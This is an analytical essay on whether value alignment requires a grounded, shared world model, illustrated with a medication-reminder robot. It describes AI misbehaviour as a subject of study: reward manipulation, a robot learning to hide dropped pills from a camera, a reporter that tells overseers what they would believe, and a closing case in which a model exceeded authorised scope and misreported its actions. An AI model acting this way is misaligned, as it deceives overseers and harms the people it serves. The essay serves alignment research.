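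The model must be accurate too. On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves. Similarly, a robot that mistakes a vitamin for the heart pill could pursue the right goal and still leave the grandmother without her medicine.

Another difficulty is that designers have to specify the goal before the agent has learned the model that the goal refers to. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a description, which could include text, pictures and recordings, and having a program find the matching structure in the learned model. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when "John Smith is healthy" and 0 otherwise. He assumes that such a program exists, and accepts that a description may match nothing in the model, or several things.

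### When the ontology changes

A robot might correctly match human goals to its model of the world, then lose that match when it learns a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a model based on quantum physics, which may not contain atoms as basic objects, it may no longer be able to calculate its utility.

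A goal about observations avoids this crisis, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may manipulate the signal.

He instead looks for a rule φ that turns each state in the new ontology into probabilities over the old states. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the corresponding old states, weighted by those probabilities. He also looks for a reverse rule, φ⁻¹, and chooses the two rules so that each model can simulate the other. If T_old and T_new are the transition tables for an action, he wants

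φ⁻¹ T_old φ ≈ T_new

We translate a state from the new model into the old ontology, predict the action's effect there, and translate the result back. This should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations.

de Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of his search program, with the probabilities rounded. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in old cell 3.

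| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well for the right end, which exists in both ontologies. For the other goal, old cell 3, the agent would go to new cell 4. This would be wrong if someone had chosen old cell 3 because it was under a lamp and the lamp turned out to be above new cell 3. The agent can't work this out from the structure of the corridor, because neither model includes the lamp.

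The pill robot could have a similar problem. Suppose it starts with the states "not swallowed" and "swallowed", worth 0 and 1, and then learns to distinguish no pills, one pill and two. The natural translation turns both "one pill" and "two pills" into "swallowed", so a double dose gets a utility of 1. The old utility function can't correct this because its ontology had no state for a double dose, so somebody has to make a new judgement about what utility a double dose should get.

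de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

### The pointers problem

A machine that serves people also has to translate their goals from their ontologies into its own. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that this is hard because people mostly value latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. The grandmother's health is a latent variable for her daughter, who infers it from visits and phone calls. The daughter wants her mother to be well, not merely to believe that she is, so a robot that falsely convinced her would not give her what she wants.

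This causes trouble for some obvious ways of teaching a robot what she values. Suppose the robot shows her videos of possible evenings and asks her to rank them. She will rank an evening low if she sees the pill on the floor, but not if the pill has rolled out of view under the fridge. The robot may therefore learn to keep dropped pills out of sight.

An AI system could ask a person to rank its possible actions, but she would have to predict what each action will do. Wentworth adds that some actions may not fit into a person's world model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. The system could also observe her behaviour, but her choices depend on her estimates, which may be wrong. Her choices also reveal little about how much she values the happiness of strangers she cannot affect.

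The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. Suppose the grandmother's heart pill is an anticoagulant and she wants it to "thin her blood". Anticoagulants slow clotting but don't make blood thinner. The robot's medical model might represent her risk of a clot, which is probably what she cares about. She might also want her late husband's ghost to be happy. Wentworth uses ghosts as an example of something people can value even though it probably corresponds to nothing in the world.

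If the robot plans with the grandmother's model, its predictions may be wrong, but some of the things she values may be undefined in a more accurate model.

A language model can help with the first example because it has learned what people usually mean by "thin blood". But a system can represent what the grandmother means without having been trained to act on it. Language skills help less with the ghost example. If she stopped believing in ghosts, she might give up the wish or keep tending her husband's grave out of respect, so the right translation depends partly on how she would want to revise her wishes.

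### What the machine represents and what people would believe

Even when a machine's model contains the right variable, people need a way to read it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with an AI system that controls a vault holding a diamond, which a camera monitors. The system predicts what the camera will show under different plans, then chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Under some plans, a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would still look good to people, even though the prediction model might represent the theft.

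One response is to train a reporter, a program that reads the prediction model's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label the training examples with the answers they believe are true. Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the prediction model represents, while a human simulator works out and reports what a person would believe from the available evidence.

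For the pill robot, the two would give these answers to the question "Did she swallow it?"

| What happened | What the camera shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She swallowed the pill | Her swallowing it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She left it on the table | The pill on the table | No | No | No |
| She hid it in her cheek | What looks like swallowing | Yes | No | Yes |

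If the training data contain only the first two kinds of evening, both reporters get every answer right, so nothing in the data distinguishes them. If ten of 1,000 training evenings are of the third kind, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. Training then favours the human simulator, for the same reason that it can favour states that track raters' beliefs over states that track facts.

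Better evidence helps but does not remove the ambiguity. A person who also had a urine test might discover the hidden pill. But the reporter could learn to simulate a person with a camera and a urine test, and would then be wrong whenever both were misleading.

Developers could also try to favour the simpler reporter, but which one is simpler depends on how the prediction model represents the world. If the model has a single variable for "swallowed", reading it should be easier than simulating a person. If it represents the evening in unfamiliar terms, translating them into human terms could be very complicated. A model that predicts people's behaviour may already represent what they believe, which would make the human simulator easier to learn.

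### Recent attempts to elicit knowledge

There is evidence that language models can contain correct information that their answers do not reveal. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments on "quirky" models in which linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. Its method trains an additional persona inside the model to reveal what the model represents, whereas related methods train a separate decoder to interpret the activations. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, but it can also use the model's ability to predict what people will believe, so it could end up reporting either what the model represents or what people would believe.

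*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that tells a language model during training how good the human oversight is, across a range of levels. Users then ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In the pill example, some training judgements could come from people who had only the grandmother's messages, some from people who also had the camera, and some from people who had urine tests as well. The model would then have to answer as if the evaluator could not be fooled. The risk is that it will instead answer for an evaluator who has excellent equipment but can still be fooled, since the training examples fit that pattern too.

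*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether asking a model is a good way to learn what it believes. It infers the model's underlying belief about a case from many responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive performance a single stated probability recovers. For the best models, the share is over 90%. Weaker models' stated probabilities are much poorer summaries of their beliefs, and those beliefs are less coherently related to their actions.

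This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what probability a capable model is acting on. However, it concerns only how consistent a model's responses are with one another. A model that based all its responses on what a person would believe could be just as consistent as one that based them on the facts it represented.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

It may also be possible to recover a world model from an agent's choices, without inspecting its activations or asking what it believes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes. This applies even if its designers never gave it an explicit model. The theorem assumes that:

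- The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can eventually reach every state from every other state.
- The agent observes the state completely and has at least two possible actions.
- The agent always chooses the same action when given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

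The earlier pill table does not meet the first condition because nothing leads from "swallowed" back to "not swallowed". Adding the next evening's pill would fix this.

An algorithm can recover the model by giving the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives and observing which one it pursues. For example, we could ask the robot to send reminders on 100 evenings and make one of these statements true: "she swallows the pill on at most k of them" or "she swallows it on more than k". Its first action indicates which one it has chosen. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 95. If its choice changes near 80, we can infer from its behaviour that a reminder works about 80% of the time.

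If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the recovered probability will be within about 6 percentage points of the truth. With n = 10,001, it will be within 0.6 points. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain an accurate model if it does so on goals that are long enough. But the theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

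They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could achieve longer goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's last assumption. A low average failure rate was enough in this small environment.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events, which matter a lot for safety. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a double dose, the formula with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of almost half a percentage point. The recovered probability could be zero, or more than five times the true figure.

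The assumption that the agent observes everything is also unrealistic for a pill robot. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that lack complete information or act partly at random. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a model.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans in areas that people cannot model themselves. This could help supply the explicit models that guaranteed safe AI requires. However, the algorithm recovers transition probabilities only between states we can already name, because we must name them to set the goals. It does not translate an unfamiliar ontology, so if we never mention dizziness, the recovered model will not include it.

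The theorem also does not establish whether the agent uses the recovered model to plan. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm can recover an agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if the agent acts almost optimally according to it. That would be closer to eliciting latent knowledge, but it depends on the agent pursuing each test goal that well.

### Would an interpretable world model be enough?

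*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), a post on an AI safety forum, argues that people could align an advanced AI system if they could fully read and edit its world model, even if they could not understand its plans or values. They would find the concept they wanted the system to pursue and then use it in one of three ways:

- They could train the existing system to pursue that concept.
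- They could keep only the world model and train a new system to act on it, which would avoid any bad goals the old system had acquired.
- They could write a planning program by hand and have it search the world model for ways to achieve the goal.

The post also suggests aiming the system at doing what people mean, or at corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction. These are alternatives to "human values", a concept that may be too confused to have a clear representation.

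The post gives two reasons to think people could read such a model. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many of the model's concepts will resemble ours. Different parts of the system will also need to use the same concepts, so the model should store them in a consistent format. Once researchers had worked out the format, they could read the whole model instead of decoding one concept at a time.

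The post also mentions evidence against a unified world model. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave consistent answers about the tower but did not mention it when asked about Rome. This suggests that the model did not store its facts about Rome in one place. The author thinks researchers may have overlooked a unified world model, or that one will appear only in more capable systems, but neither explanation gives people a way to read the models they have.

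A commenter on the post objected that a world model can describe the same situation in different ways, so several of its concepts might roughly match a human one. The commenter added that training determines which concepts the model learns at all, and concluded that people would have to influence how it learned and could not just search the finished model for a good goal. The author replied that this might be true of human values but that the other targets should be more definite, and acknowledged that the post assumes natural abstractions exist.

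Another commenter was optimistic about finding concepts such as chairs, but not human values. There are many ways to test whether a system has the right concept of a chair, but a person's behaviour fits many accounts of what they value. Someone else replied that even small language models have signals, easy to identify, for whether a text expresses happiness or sadness. But expressed happiness is a poor measure of whether people have what they value. For example, the daughter would sound happy if the robot had falsely convinced her that her mother was well.

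Another objection was that two agents with the same ontology could have completely different purposes. The author agreed, but said the proposal was to use the ontology to specify a purpose, not to assume a good one would come with it. This answers the objection, but people still need a reliable way to make the system pursue the concept they chose.

The proposal would help most with concepts like "swallowed". If the family could find the variable for "swallowed" in the robot's model, they could give the robot a goal about the pill instead of the camera. They could also check directly whether the model represented tonight's pill as swallowed, though they would still need other evidence to know whether the model was right.

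Interpretability tools would help less with consent. The robot might have separate variables for whether the grandmother says yes, whether she takes the pill without resisting, and whether she understands what the pill does and is willing to take it. The family could use the tools to see all three and predict when they would differ, but not to determine which one the robot should respect when she says yes only to make it go away.

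## Whether value alignment requires a shared world model

The precondition claim is that reliable value alignment requires a world model that is grounded, shared and checkable. Each requirement needs its own argument and has three versions, from strongest to weakest. Without the property, alignment might be impossible, possible but unreliable, or merely harder.

A timer that unlocks the grandmother's pillbox at eight each evening does what she wants on most evenings without representing anything, which is enough to refute the claim that alignment is impossible without a shared world model. The claim that alignment is harder without one is easy to accept but not very informative, since few people would deny that a robot is easier to align if its model is about real pills and the family can test it. The serious dispute is over whether a system can be reliably aligned without such a model.

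### Grounding, checking and reliability

Grounding matters for reliability when people's beliefs are wrong. If raters are wrong about heart pills, a system whose states track the pills themselves can give better advice than one whose states track the raters' beliefs. But a system could get much of the same benefit by tracking the beliefs of people who keep testing what they believe, so this argument shows only that the system's states must depend on the facts, either directly or through people's beliefs.

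A model can be accurate even if nobody can check it. A robot caring for a grandmother might treat her well for years using such a model, but her family would have little reason to trust the robot in advance. Checking also helps keep a model accurate. Suppose each month brings a 1% chance of some change that makes the robot's model wrong, such as a new prescription. If nobody checks, the model has about a 70% chance of still being right after three years (0.99³⁶). A monthly check that found and corrected every error would keep the chance near 99%.

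Whether the model must also be shared is harder to settle, and most of the published arguments are about this.

### From behaviour to values

The usual case for sharing starts from how a machine could learn what somebody values by watching them:

1. What people value concerns states of affairs, such as whether the grandmother is well.
2. People choose actions according to what they believe those actions will do.
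3. An action is therefore evidence of what someone values only in combination with what that person believed.
4. So a machine that learns values from behaviour, and is wrong about the person's beliefs, is liable to be wrong about the values too.
5. A machine that is wrong about someone's values will act in accordance with them only by luck.

Suppose Sunday's pill is still in the box at bedtime. The grandmother may have decided against taking it, or she may think she already took it. The robot sees the same full compartment in both cases, but it should respect her decision in the first and remind her in the second.

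Rane and colleagues give examples with higher stakes. If people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, a machine should not conclude that they don't want the money. Similarly, an automatic braking system should not infer that a driver who fails to see a car in the blind spot wants to hit it.

The fourth step includes the word "liable" because some mistakes about beliefs do no harm. If the grandmother believes it is Tuesday but the robot infers that she believes it is Monday, the robot will still interpret her correctly as long as a pill is due on both days. The step also applies only to machines that learn from behaviour. A machine that can ask her questions has another source of evidence, although it must interpret her answers.

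### The café and the unlocked building

Rane and colleagues turned this argument into a model and an experiment. They imagine Alice, who wants a coffee and strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

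The standard method for learning from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, makes this mistake. It watches a path and works out which rewards would explain it:

P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / P(path)

To calculate P(path | R), the learner asks how probable each step would be for someone who wanted R and planned, with occasional lapses, using the true transition function T. But people often plan with a simplified model of the situation, which Rane and colleagues call a construal. Alice's construal has its own transition function, T̃, in which every building is an obstacle. Their alternative infers the reward and the construal together:

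P(R, T̃ | path) = P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(path)

They compared the two methods on simulated walkers in three mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks with a few passable gaps, representing the unlocked buildings. Some walkers used the gaps and others treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but did not notice the gaps. She could reach pink without them in only one maze, so she went to pink once and to yellow twice. The reward-only learner confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred pink.

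A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that when a walker thinks she can reach both goals, she goes to the one she prefers 95% of the time, and when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one. The reward-only learner assumes she always sees a way to both. A walker who prefers pink would then produce this record with probability 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002, and a walker who prefers yellow with probability 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. If the learner starts by treating both preferences as equally likely, it ends up 95% sure of yellow.

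The joint learner also considers walkers who miss the gaps. One who misses them and prefers pink would produce the record with probability 0.95, because she had a choice in only one maze. One who misses them and prefers yellow would produce it with probability 0.05. If all four combinations of preference and construal were equally likely at first, the joint learner ends up about 91% sure of pink. (The real learners also used the details of each route.)

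Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had noticed the gaps and which goal the walker preferred.

| Walker | People who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Notices the gaps, prefers pink | 99% |
| Misses the gaps, prefers pink | 70% |
| Notices the gaps, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Misses the gaps, prefers yellow | 98% |

People's judgements of the walkers' preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and at 0.757 with the reward-only learner's. Each correlation uses only four points, one for each kind of walker, and the hard case accounts for much of the difference. The figures fit the theory but can't measure precisely how much better the joint learner describes people.

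The instructions also told participants that each walker would choose the preferred goal if it seemed accessible, and that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who had missed the gaps. Even with this help, three in ten participants got the hard case wrong. The study therefore shows that most people can reason about another person's construal once someone has pointed out the possibility, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

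The joint learner also had help from Rane and colleagues, who told it which feature people might overlook, so it had to consider only two construals. They acknowledge that a real situation has countless features and that their hard-coded method would not be enough. If a person could notice or miss each of 20 features, there would be about a million construals to compare.

### How large the mistake can be

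Rane and colleagues also use a theorem by Viano and colleagues to limit how much a machine can lose by ignoring construals. Take a machine that learns from Alice while allowing for her construal, and another that assumes she planned with the true map. The difference between how well the two would then perform on the true task is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

R_max is the size of the largest reward, positive or negative, from a single step. The discount rate γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. D measures the mismatch between the true transition function and the person's by adding up the differences in the probability of each next state and taking the worst case.

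Suppose the grandmother thinks a reminder works 70% of the time, but it works 80% of the time. The probabilities of "swallowed" and "not swallowed" are each off by 0.1, so D is 0.2. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.2 = 18.

With these numbers, the total discounted reward can't be more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 or less than −10, so no two machines can differ by more than 20. A limit of 18 therefore rules out almost nothing, and once D is above about 0.22, the limit is higher than 20 and rules out nothing. Alice gives no chance to a step that would certainly succeed, which makes D equal to 2, far above 0.22.

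The formula shows that a small misunderstanding is compatible with a large loss, especially in tasks where distant rewards matter. With γ = 0.5, which gives distant rewards less weight, the same mismatch gives a limit of only 0.4, when the largest possible gap is 4. Rane and colleagues take the formula to show that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch, but it gives only an upper limit, so a large mismatch doesn't have to cause a large loss. For example, a machine could misread Alice's map completely and lose nothing if the bakery was closed that day.

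### Modelling a belief without adopting it

The joint learner succeeds because it keeps both the true map and Alice's, and never plans with hers. If it did, it would take her to the fast-food restaurant, since the bakery would appear out of reach. Because it has both maps, it can offer to show her the way through the building.

The experiment therefore supports a weaker requirement than a shared model. The machine has to represent the person's beliefs but doesn't have to share them, and the person doesn't need to know anything about the machine's model. Rane and colleagues write that modelling construals creates a shared conceptual framework, but in their simulation only the machine models the other's beliefs.

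Even this weaker requirement can be hard to meet. The learner could represent Alice's map because its own map contained everything in hers, as well as what hers left out. But suppose the grandmother skips her pill because she expects it to make her dizzy, and the robot's ontology has no concept of dizziness. However many evenings it watches her, the robot can't represent her belief, and it may conclude that she doesn't care about her heart. A machine's ontology must include the distinctions that a person's choices depend on.

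In *Concept Alignment*, the other paper by Rane and colleagues, an adult has the richer model. Young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Rane and colleagues say that an adult and a child might struggle to agree on how to share the juice fairly. An adult who understands the child's mistake doesn't have to make it to predict that the child will want the tall glass. But even with a perfect model of the child's beliefs, the adult still has to decide whether a fair division gives the child the same amount of juice or an amount that looks the same to the child.

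### Whether alignment requires language

Sometimes a person's behaviour doesn't show what they want. If, in all three mazes, the pink goal could have been reached only through the gaps, a walker who missed them would have gone to yellow every time, whichever goal she preferred. By the simplified calculation above, the joint learner would assign only a 35% probability to her preferring pink. This avoids the reward-only learner's overconfidence but leaves her preference uncertain, so the obvious solution is to ask her.

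LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. The argument has three premises:

1. Value alignment is a kind of principal-agent problem, which can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).
2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about the transfer of information and not about conflicting values.
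3. Language is a uniquely flexible way of transferring information, because people can combine words to describe their goals as precisely as they like.

The second premise comes from economics. In an idealised model where neither party hides anything, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal would have done, even if their interests conflict. Conversely, two parties with identical interests can fail because they lack information. In one of LaCroix's examples, the principal chooses a number and both players win if the agent guesses it. If there are ten numbers and the players can't communicate, they will lose nine times out of ten.

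LaCroix also doubts that behaviour could replace language. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and in a dangerous situation a machine may not have time to observe enough of it. People's values also change, so what the machine learned in training may be out of date.

Holding up a few fingers would solve the number game, however, and LaCroix accepts that simple signals are enough to align simple values. The argument is therefore about complex goals in complex surroundings. Even there, the premises show that some rich channel of information is necessary, but the claim that only language could provide it rests mainly on how people cooperate. The argument gives much better support to LaCroix's weaker fallback conclusion that language is highly valuable for alignment.

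The second premise also fits machines less well than employees. A contract works by giving an agent with its own interests a reason to comply. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, says that a machine has no inherent values, only the objectives people program into it. Since nobody can specify those objectives completely and correctly, a bad objective can cause misalignment even when no information is missing. If a robot maximises the number of times the lid opens, the family cannot improve it by talking to it unless talking can change what it maximises.

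Developers do use language to align AI systems. *Gen AI and research integrity* describes OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches models the text of safety specifications and trains them to reason about those specifications before answering. LaCroix (2024) is pessimistic about language models and describes their output as literally meaningless, a claim that depends on disputed arguments about grounding. But LaCroix also accepts that a merely functional command of language might be enough to solve some kinds of misalignment.

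Language is a way of building a shared model more than an alternative to one. A written rule that no pill may be "taken" twice is useless if the robot and the family mean different things by "taken". LaCroix notes that people need richer language when they have less common ground, so a machine with an unfamiliar view of the world would need to explain and ask more than a colleague would.

### Recognising when a value is at stake

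A machine may be able to discuss a value well and still not notice when a situation threatens that value. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, argue that noticing requires three abilities: understanding what human values are, reasoning about people's intentions, and representing the causal effects of actions. They call alignment strong if a system has these abilities, and weak if it behaves acceptably because of its instructions or programming, without understanding the values involved.

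Weak alignment can be enough for a value when people can list the ways of violating it. For example, a program can protect privacy by refusing to disclose certain kinds of data, without understanding why people want privacy. Khamassi and colleagues think dignity is different because nobody can list in advance all the ways of violating it. A pillbox that never releases two pills within 20 hours is weakly aligned with the grandmother's health. A robot would need something closer to strong alignment to notice that offering her the pill six times might humiliate her.

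Khamassi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All three gave good answers when a question mentioned dignity, and could explain why Kant thought it wrong to use a person merely as a means. The researchers then described a wealthy family whose picnic canopy is missing a pole, and who ask their two servants to take turns holding up the corner. They asked the chatbots how often the servants should swap. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed a schedule, such as every 15 to 30 minutes, and did not object to using a person as a pole. Gemini gave different answers when the researchers repeated the question, including one that rejected the arrangement as exploitative.

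In another question, a man wants a recipe for fish that was in his freezer during a week-long power cut. Only Copilot warned at once that the fish might be unsafe. ChatGPT and Gemini could explain that refrozen food is dangerous, but they didn't initially connect this with the power cut.

These are different kinds of failure. The chatbots that missed the danger in the fish had failed to work out the state of the freezer, so a better model of the situation would have helped. The chatbots that scheduled the servants had an accurate model of the picnic but failed to identify a question of dignity. Some people would dispute that it was one, since waiters also stand and work while others relax. Khamassi and colleagues anticipate this comparison and reply that waiters agree to such work in their contracts.

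The chatbots are now several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction between strong and weak alignment is less dated, and it supports the claim that alignment is unreliable without a causal model, at least for values that can't be reduced to a list and in unforeseen situations. It gives less support to the claim that the model must be shared, because Khamassi and colleagues say that the machine need not represent causes and intentions as people do.

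### Describing a situation before judging it

Takahashi claims more generally that "value alignment stands upon state-representation alignment". People can compare or dispute a value judgement only if they can process the description of the situation that it judges. If the daughter says that last night went badly but the robot logged that it went well, they may disagree about what matters, or they may be judging different things, such as her mother's distress and the empty compartment. Takahashi presents aligning state representations first as a practical order of work and does not claim that facts are more important than values.

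*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes a similar order. A value alignment function A_v scores how well each thing in a domain accords with a value v. A grounding function fixes what the values mean in that domain, and a person's value system then combines them according to their importance to that person.

Suppose the two values are health and autonomy, and the robot can either keep offering the pill until the grandmother gives in or offer it once and accept her answer. The value system is a weighted sum, with scores and weights invented for this example.

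| | Offer until she gives in | Offer once |
|---|---|---|
| Health score | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Autonomy score | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total with the grandmother's weights (0.3 health, 0.7 autonomy) | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Total with the daughter's weights (0.7 health, 0.3 autonomy) | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Suppose the robot has learned the grandmother's weights exactly, but treats her outstretched hand as free consent and gives repeated offers an autonomy score of 1.0. The total score for repeated offers then rises from 0.44 to 1.0, and the robot will press her to take the pill even though it is applying her own priorities. More precise weights would not help, because the error is in how the robot describes the evening, as Takahashi's order of work would suggest.

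The table also shows the limits of that order. The grandmother and her daughter agree on every score and still prefer different actions.

### Success without an explicit model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback seems to contradict the claim that value alignment requires a shared world model. Developers usually train on raters' choices without asking how the raters understood the situation. According to *Technical foundations of large language models*, the resulting models give more helpful and precise answers and are more likely to follow ethical guidelines.

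Takahashi replies that such training works where people and the machine already represent the situation in compatible ways, even if nobody has made this explicit. This is plausible for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing before any rater sees their answers. A rater who prefers "ask her doctor before changing the dose" doesn't need to explain what a doctor or a dose is.

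However, the reply could make the claim impossible to refute if every success of feedback training counts as proof of a tacit shared model. To test the reply, researchers would first have to measure how much a model's representations overlap with people's, and then check whether the same amount of feedback works better where the overlap is greater. Takahashi reports no such test.

The reply also weakens the precondition claim. If tacit overlap is enough for feedback training to work, then tolerable alignment does not require an explicit model that outsiders can inspect. Outsiders might still need such a model to find out where the overlap ends.

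How well feedback training works also depends on what we count as success. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* objects that no single set of human values is both uncontroversial and detailed enough for a model to learn, so we have to ask whose values the raters express. LaCroix (2024) warns against confusing a useful system with an aligned one. If most raters would approve of six polite reminders, training on their ratings could produce an assistant that the grandmother finds oppressive even though the raters find it helpful. Feedback training still improves ordinary answers, which is good evidence against the view that alignment can't begin until researchers have solved the problem of shared concepts.

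### Machines that accept correction

A machine that accepts correction might need to know much less about people's values than one that doesn't. If a robot stops whenever a grandmother tells it to, it doesn't have to predict everything she would dislike. McKinlay and colleagues found that this openness to correction, called corrigibility, was among the prominent concerns behind research on value alignment.

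Deference reduces what the robot has to know, but the robot must still recognise that "oh, leave it" is an instruction to stop, and know whether the daughter can overrule it. It must also judge when to ask before acting, because saying "stop" afterwards cannot undo a double dose.

Suppose the robot takes 40 actions each evening and the grandmother would object to one in 100. If it asks about every action, it needs almost no model of her wishes, but she has to answer 40 questions an evening. If it asks only when it expects an objection, and misses one objection in five, then about once every 12 or 13 evenings it will do something she objects to without asking first (40 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.08 times per evening). To avoid both unwanted actions and too many questions, the robot needs a good model of what she might object to, but not of everything she wants.

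To correct a machine, a person also has to know what it has done. The daughter can't object to a second pill if the log doesn't mention it. So when a machine defers to people, it matters less that it learns their values in full and more that they can check its account of events.

### Cooperation between different world views

People with very different beliefs about the world can work together. A nurse who believes in an afterlife can care for a patient who does not, and they can agree on the dose of a heart pill. If the precondition claim meant that the shared world model had to be complete, ordinary human cooperation would refute it.

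Rane and colleagues allow for some differences between people's concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, they say that two people can easily talk about apples even if one thinks of a red, sweet apple and the other of a green, tart one. But they think people find it easier to align with each other than with machines, because people already conceive of the world in similar ways. The nurse and the patient disagree about the afterlife, but they have similar bodies and senses, speak the same language, and have both spent their lives among other people. Their success is therefore poor evidence about a machine that might have much less in common with them.

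A more defensible claim is that value alignment requires sharing only the parts of a world model that are relevant to the task. A nurse and a patient, for example, have to agree on the pill, the dose and what counts as a refusal, or be able to translate between their ways of describing them. They don't have to agree on anything else unless it affects a decision, as it might if the patient refused treatment on religious grounds.

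*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also argues against requiring everybody to accept one vision of a good life. It proposes "thick models of value", which would represent values and norms with enough structure for a system to distinguish a lasting value from a passing preference. For example, the grandmother may refuse the pill tonight because she is tired, or because she has decided to stop taking it. The proposal suggests that a shared model of physical events would not be enough for alignment, because the model must also represent what people care about and how they came to care about it.

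### Why knowing the world does not supply the aim

A shared world model could be necessary for value alignment and still be far from sufficient. The same transition function T can be combined with any reward function R. A nurse and a poisoner may have the same accurate model of what a double dose would do to a patient, and the model helps each of them achieve their goal.

Adding a model of values is not enough for alignment, because a system can represent what people value without pursuing it. A good fraudster, for example, understands what a victim cares about. Khamassi and colleagues accept that a system could have all three abilities they consider necessary and still be misaligned, if it ranked values differently or intended to do harm. They also quote the philosopher Kathinka Evers, who told them that people are very good at interpreting human dignity so that it applies to only one ethnic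 group.

LaCroix (2026) divides the sources of misalignment into objectives, information and principals (the people whose interests the system serves). Fixing one does not guarantee any improvement in the others. For example, a pill robot could have a transparent, accurate model and do exactly what the daughter had asked, but still be misaligned with her mother, the person it was supposed to help, because it ignored her. *Full-Stack Alignment* extends the point to organisations, since a system that perfectly serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with other people's.

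### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go, without checking back, beyond the tasks people had authorised, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

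According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had nevertheless improved at completing complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles.

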